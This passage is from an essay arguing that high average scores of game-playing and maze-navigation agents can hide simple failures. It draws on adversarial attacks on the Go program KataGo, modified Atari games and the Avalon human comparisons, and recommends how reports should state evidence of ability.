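If all three are true of the same agent, and "navigates" means the same thing throughout, the report overstates the agent's ability.

### Testing the premises

The published claims are mostly about scores. DeepMind called Banino and colleagues' result "super-human". A reader could easily take that to mean the agent could solve every maze a person can, but even DeepMind did not claim this.

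The claims and the failures also concern different agents, since Ruderman and colleagues did not search for failures in Banino and colleagues' agent. The failures contradict a claim of general ability only if it is about the agents that failed. For other agents, they show that good average performance doesn't rule out such failures.

In the everyday sense of the word, navigating well very plausibly includes being able to solve simple mazes. We would still call someone a good navigator if they made an occasional mistake, but not if they got lost in the same small building every time. If "navigate" only means scoring well on a particular generator's mazes, however, an agent can navigate well and still fail to solve simple mazes.

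The maze study provides strong evidence that the agents fail, but the evidence that people would succeed is weaker because it rests on how simple the mazes look.

The argument casts doubt on the common inference that an agent with a human-level average on random mazes can solve the mazes that people can solve. One clear counterexample is enough to make that inference unsafe, and the simplified mazes are very likely counterexamples. The published scores may still be correct, and some agents with good scores may have no hidden weakness.

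### Objections

Researchers who claimed only an average can still defend it as correct, but most readers want to know how the agent would do outside the generator's mazes. The average is a good guide to that only if the new mazes are similar and occur in similar proportions. Readers are more likely to forget this when the headline is "human-level navigation" than when it is "mean score on random_maze".

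Failures on mazes outside the training distribution still count against a claim of better-than-human navigation if the claim covers those mazes, even though the agent had no chance to learn them and the training algorithm may not be at fault. Banino and colleagues' human player had 10 practice episodes in each task, and nobody would expect the player to then fail on a simpler maze from another generator. If the claim covers only mazes from the training generator, the agent's failures on other mazes don't count against it.

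The failures may also be too rare to matter. Suppose a company puts delivery robots in 5,000 buildings, where each makes 100 trips a day. Model A fails at random on one trip in 10,000. Model B always fails in one building in 10,000, all of the same kind, and never fails elsewhere. The expected number of failures is 50 a day for both models. Model A's failures are spread across the buildings, and a second attempt nearly always works. With model B, there is a 61% chance that none of the buildings is of the bad kind and every delivery arrives, and a 39% chance that at least one building never gets a delivery.

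If only the total number of failed deliveries matters, the company can treat the two models as equally good, but the customers in the bad building can't. The calculation also assumes that the buildings are a random sample. If a developer copies the bad layout across a housing estate, or someone who wants the robots to fail chooses where to send them, the figure of one in 10,000 no longer applies.

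People might also fail in mazes designed to exploit their weaknesses, but this would be hard to test. A local search that makes 50 altered copies of a maze, tests each copy 20 times and repeats this for ten rounds needs 10,000 episodes. At 90 seconds each, that is 250 hours of play. People would also improve during the search, whereas an agent's network stays fixed, and only a person's first attempt at each maze would test them on an unfamiliar one.

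Even if the search did find mazes that defeat most people but not the agent, the agent would still fail in simple mazes that people solve, so the claim that it does at least as well as people in every maze would be false. Such mazes would be a good reason not to call the agent worse than people overall, since each would fail in some mazes that the other can solve.

The agents in the maze study date from 2018, so the study is poor evidence that any particular current agent fails. But the higher average scores of later agents don't show that the problem has gone away. The only way to find out whether a current agent has it is to run a new adversarial search against that agent.

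### Why people must play the same mazes

An agent may fail in a maze because the maze is hard for everyone. Comparing its score there with a human average from random mazes would be unfair, because the search picked that maze because the agent did badly in it. The success rates below are invented to illustrate this.

| | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Random mazes | 97% | 95% |
| Selected maze that is hard for everyone | 2% | 6% |
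| Selected maze that exposes a weakness of the agent | 2% | 98% |

The agent's 2% in both selected mazes is far below the human average of 95%. But testing people in those mazes shows that only one maze reveals a weakness specific to the agent.

In *Avalon*, Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues compared people and agents on the same tasks. Avalon is a 3D survival game in which the player looks for food and avoids dangers such as predators and cliffs. It has 20 kinds of task, and the researchers generated 50 fixed test worlds for each. Thirty-two volunteers wearing virtual reality headsets played for about 215 hours in total. At least five people played each of the 1,000 worlds, after practising in two worlds for each kind of task. The researchers tested the agents in the same 1,000 worlds, which the agents had not seen in training.

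Albrecht and colleagues rescaled the scores so that random play is 0 and the human average is 1. Their best agent, which used the IMPALA algorithm and trained for 500 million steps, averaged 0.228 over all 20 kinds of task. It scored 0.731 when it only had to pick up and eat nearby food, but 0.040 on the "navigate" task, where several obstacles lie between the player and the food.

The agents tested in Avalon are so far below human level that the results can't show whether a human-level average hides failures. The test worlds were also random, not chosen by a search to defeat an agent. But the same design would work for adversarial mazes, with a search choosing the mazes and people who had never seen them then playing them.

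Human players can also help find faulty tasks. Albrecht and colleagues replaced worlds that players had reported as practically impossible, though only one turned out to be impossible. Replacing unpopular worlds is reasonable for a general benchmark, but in an adversarial test it would bias the comparison in people's favor by removing mazes they fail. A maze should stay in the test if a route planner finds a route that can be completed within the time limit.

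A fair test also has to give people the same view and time limit as the agent. People should practise the controls in other mazes first, so that clumsy steering doesn't count as getting lost. Each person should play each maze only once, because a second attempt would measure memory of it.

Fairly few people are needed if nearly all of them succeed. If five out of five people solve a maze, we can be 95% confident only that more than 55% of similar people would. With twenty out of twenty, that lower bound rises to 86%. The agent is much easier to test and can run hundreds of times in the same maze.

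### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The argument about mazes lacks human results, but research on the board game Go has them. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it. KataGo, an open-source program trained mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human under normal conditions. Before each move, it uses its neural network to search possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches.

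Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to its weights.

An early attacker won 99.9% of its games against the Go program KataGo, when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then blocked such passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often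 until one move before the capture.

This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and human amateurs beat the attacker, so we can't rank the players in a single order of strength. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy by studying its games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage.

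In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) call a system "human-robust" in a given environment if an all-knowing observer could never substantially improve its results by letting a person of ordinary skill make some of its decisions. This counts as an improvement only if the person would make the better choice consistently and on purpose, without knowing how the game will turn out. They conclude that KataGo fails this test because an amateur could avoid its mistakes against the attackers virtually every time.

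A program can lose games and still be human-robust. If KataGo lost to a much stronger program, an amateur taking over would lose too, so the defeat wouldn't count against it. In a maze, the equivalent test would let a person take over once the agent was lost, with only the agent's view and what it had seen so far. If the person regularly found the goal, the agent would not be human-robust in that maze.

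The Go results also help answer two of the objections. The losing positions arise through legal moves under the rules KataGo trained on, so they are harder to dismiss as a different task, even if they hardly ever came up in training. KataGo had also been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of these weaknesses. KataGo lost nearly every game once an opponent could aim for a weakness that years of ordinary play had not exposed.

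The comparison with mazes is limited because the attacker responds to KataGo's moves throughout the game, which gives it more control than someone who builds a maze and then leaves the agent alone. We can't infer from the 97% figure how many mazes would defeat a navigation agent.

### Defences in Go

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon won none of 50 games against the retrained program, even when KataGo used only 32 visits.

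Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained program, and the attacker started winning again. Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. The last column of the table compares the computing power used to train the attacker with that used to train the program.

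| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
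| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high because the vision transformer trained for a relatively short time. Adapting the existing attacker to the transformer took less compute than training the transformer.

In the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to beat each new attacker in over 95% of games with 256 visits, but the next attacker usually found a variation that worked, at least when KataGo searched little. People can hardly tell these variations apart and find them about equally easy to defend against. Navigation researchers would face the same problem if they retrained an agent on its failures and then tested it only on similar ones.

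Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker against the final program, without using any from the nine rounds. With 5% of the program's training compute, this attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence had therefore made some attacks much harder. It also seems to have made the program weaker in ordinary play, since the undefended KataGo of 2022 beat it in 66% of games.

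Another attacker found an unrelated weakness, which training against ring attacks had not prevented. It got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rules then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo is still superhuman.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues provided, the combined network reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. It also won 60.9% of games against a set of KataGo models, while a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games won 53.6%. Ordinary strength and resistance to attack can therefore improve together. But the 24 games contain attacks on an earlier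 program, and results from other defences suggest that an attacker trained against the new network might do much better.

These figures describe programs from 2022 to 2024, and current versions of KataGo may do better or worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Still, the results show that a program that beats people by a wide margin on average can make simple mistakes, and that withstanding known attacks is poor evidence that it will withstand new ones.

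### Easier Atari games

A simpler test is to make a task easier and see whether the agent's score falls. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, did this with Atari games by changing values in the games' memory. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the deadly monkeys and coconuts.

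Their example from Pong, a simple version of table tennis, helps explain why an agent can fail at an easier game. The computer opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can learn to locate the ball from the paddle's position. In the changed version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This should make it easier to beat, but an agent that relied on the paddle can no longer use it to locate the ball.

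Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people, without selecting skilled players, and assigned each of them one of 15 games. Participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game and a changed version for 15 minutes each, in that order. Their scores were higher on the changed version in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and noticeably lower in Ms. Pac-Man. The agents, which had trained only on the originals, mostly did much worse on the changed versions. The IMPALA agent's score fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games, and the drops for the other standard algorithms were larger.

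Blüml and colleagues chose these versions because most agents did worse in them and because they expected people not to, so the figure of 10 out of 15 doesn't estimate how often agents fail when a game changes. On a wider set of changes to 17 games, IMPALA stayed above the expert human reference on average. People always played the changed version last, so practice may explain some of their improvement. A second group that played the original twice would show how much.

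The change to Ms. Pac-Man is the most relevant to navigation because it was a new maze layout, and it also produced the clearest drop in people's scores. Blüml and colleagues suggest that players were tired or had learned safe routes that didn't work in the new layout. The agents' scores fell much further, but the drop in people's scores is still a good reason to test people in the mazes where navigation agents fail, however easy those mazes look.

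The Atari agents trained on one version of each game, so they are more like the agents that Mirowski and colleagues trained in a single maze than like agents that see a new maze every episode. This makes their failures less surprising. KataGo's failures are harder to explain this way, since it played a huge variety of Go games against itself.

The pattern isn't limited to navigation, but these examples don't show how common it is, because researchers are more likely to publish a search that finds a dramatic failure than one that finds nothing. In the driving and racing studies, agents also tended to fail on difficult roads, where a person would expect them to.

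### When the average itself is uncertain

A reported average can also be unreliable because training is partly random. The same method can produce a good agent in one run and a bad one in the next, as ACCEL probably did in the Maze layout. If researchers report only one or two runs, or leave out the confidence interval, readers can't tell whether one method is better than another.

More training runs and test episodes would make the average more precise, but it could still hide failures on particular mazes. A study could also find a maze where an agent fails in 200 out of 200 new runs and still have only a rough estimate of the agent's average performance.

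The two problems overlap when researchers run an agent several times in each maze. Suppose it runs ten times in each of 50 random mazes, and fails every run in one maze and none in the others. It fails in 10 of 500 episodes, or 2%. If we treat the episodes as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 4%. But all the failures come from one maze out of 50, so the interval for the share of mazes where the agent fails is much wider, about 0.05% to 11%. More runs in the same 50 mazes wouldn't narrow it.

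Some methods for making averages more reliable also hide failures. Following Agarwal and colleagues (2021), Blüml and colleagues summarise their agents' results with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so that a few extreme results can't dominate. If an agent's human-normalised scores are 0% on two tasks and 110% on the other six, the ordinary mean is 82.5%, but the interquartile mean is 110% because it leaves out both zeros. This makes sense for comparing training methods, where a single odd run can be misleading, but it is a bad choice if the zeros are the failures that matter.

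Albrecht and colleagues recommend another measure from Agarwal and colleagues, the optimality gap. With 1 as the human average, it can be calculated as

optimality gap = (1/N) × Σ max(0, 1 − S),

where S is the agent's score in one of N worlds. An agent that scores 1.3 in nine worlds and 0 in the tenth has an average of 1.17, which is better than human. Its optimality gap is 0.1, because a very good score in one world can't make up for a bad score in another. The calculation has to treat each world separately. If we average the scores first, S is 1.17 and the gap disappears.

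### What a report should state

To support a claim about navigation ability, a report needs to describe the maze generator in enough detail for readers to tell which mazes it can't produce. The surest way is to publish the generator's code and settings. The report should also give the number of training runs, the average score and a confidence interval that treats mazes, not episodes, as the random sample.

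Success rates for individual mazes would be more informative than the average alone. A simple chart could show how many mazes the agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves. If the score is total points, the report should also state how often the agent reaches the goal at least once.

The report should then show the worst solvable maze that a search found, with the agent's success rate in new runs. That rate is only an upper limit on the agent's worst-case performance, so readers also need to know how hard the researchers searched. Samvelyan points out that the Go attackers required training and computationally intensive tree search, while MADRID searched for weaknesses in a football agent without any training. A statement that researchers "searched for failures" could describe either method.

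Tseng and colleagues measure a Go program's resistance by the least compute needed to train an attacker that beats it at a chosen rate. Here too we can know only an upper limit, since an attack that takes less compute may exist. A similar measure for mazes would be the number of times the search ran the agent before finding a solvable maze that the agent fails more than, say, 90% of the time. If the search found no such maze, the report should say how many runs it made before stopping. Running the same search on a simpler agent would help readers judge whether the number is large.

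The comparison also needs human results on the selected mazes. Collecting them need not take as long as Avalon's 215 hours, since 20 people each playing 20 mazes for up to three minutes would play for at most 20 hours in total. The study should include random mazes as well as selected ones, so that players can't assume every maze is unusual.

The table shows what such a report might contain for an invented agent.

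| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Generator | Mazes of 15 by 15 cells with one route between any two cells; code and settings published |
| Average success | 99.1% over 1,000 new mazes, with a confidence interval and results for each of five training runs |
| Success in individual mazes | Above 95% in 985 mazes, between 50% and 95% in 11, below 10% in 4 |
| Worst maze found | Nine walls; the agent succeeds in 1 of 100 new runs |
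| Search | Local search, including mazes that the generator can't produce; 40,000 runs of the agent; a route planner checks every maze |
| People in the worst maze | 19 of 20 succeed on their first attempt, with the same view and time limit |

This agent's high average would be accurate, but the agent would still have a serious weakness that people don't share. Which matters more would depend on the reader's purpose.

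Many researchers won't have the time or money for an adversarial search and a human study, but they can still publish a useful result if they claim only what their evidence supports. For Banino and colleagues' agent, the claim would be that it scored higher on average than one professional player in randomly generated mazes on an 11 by 11 grid.
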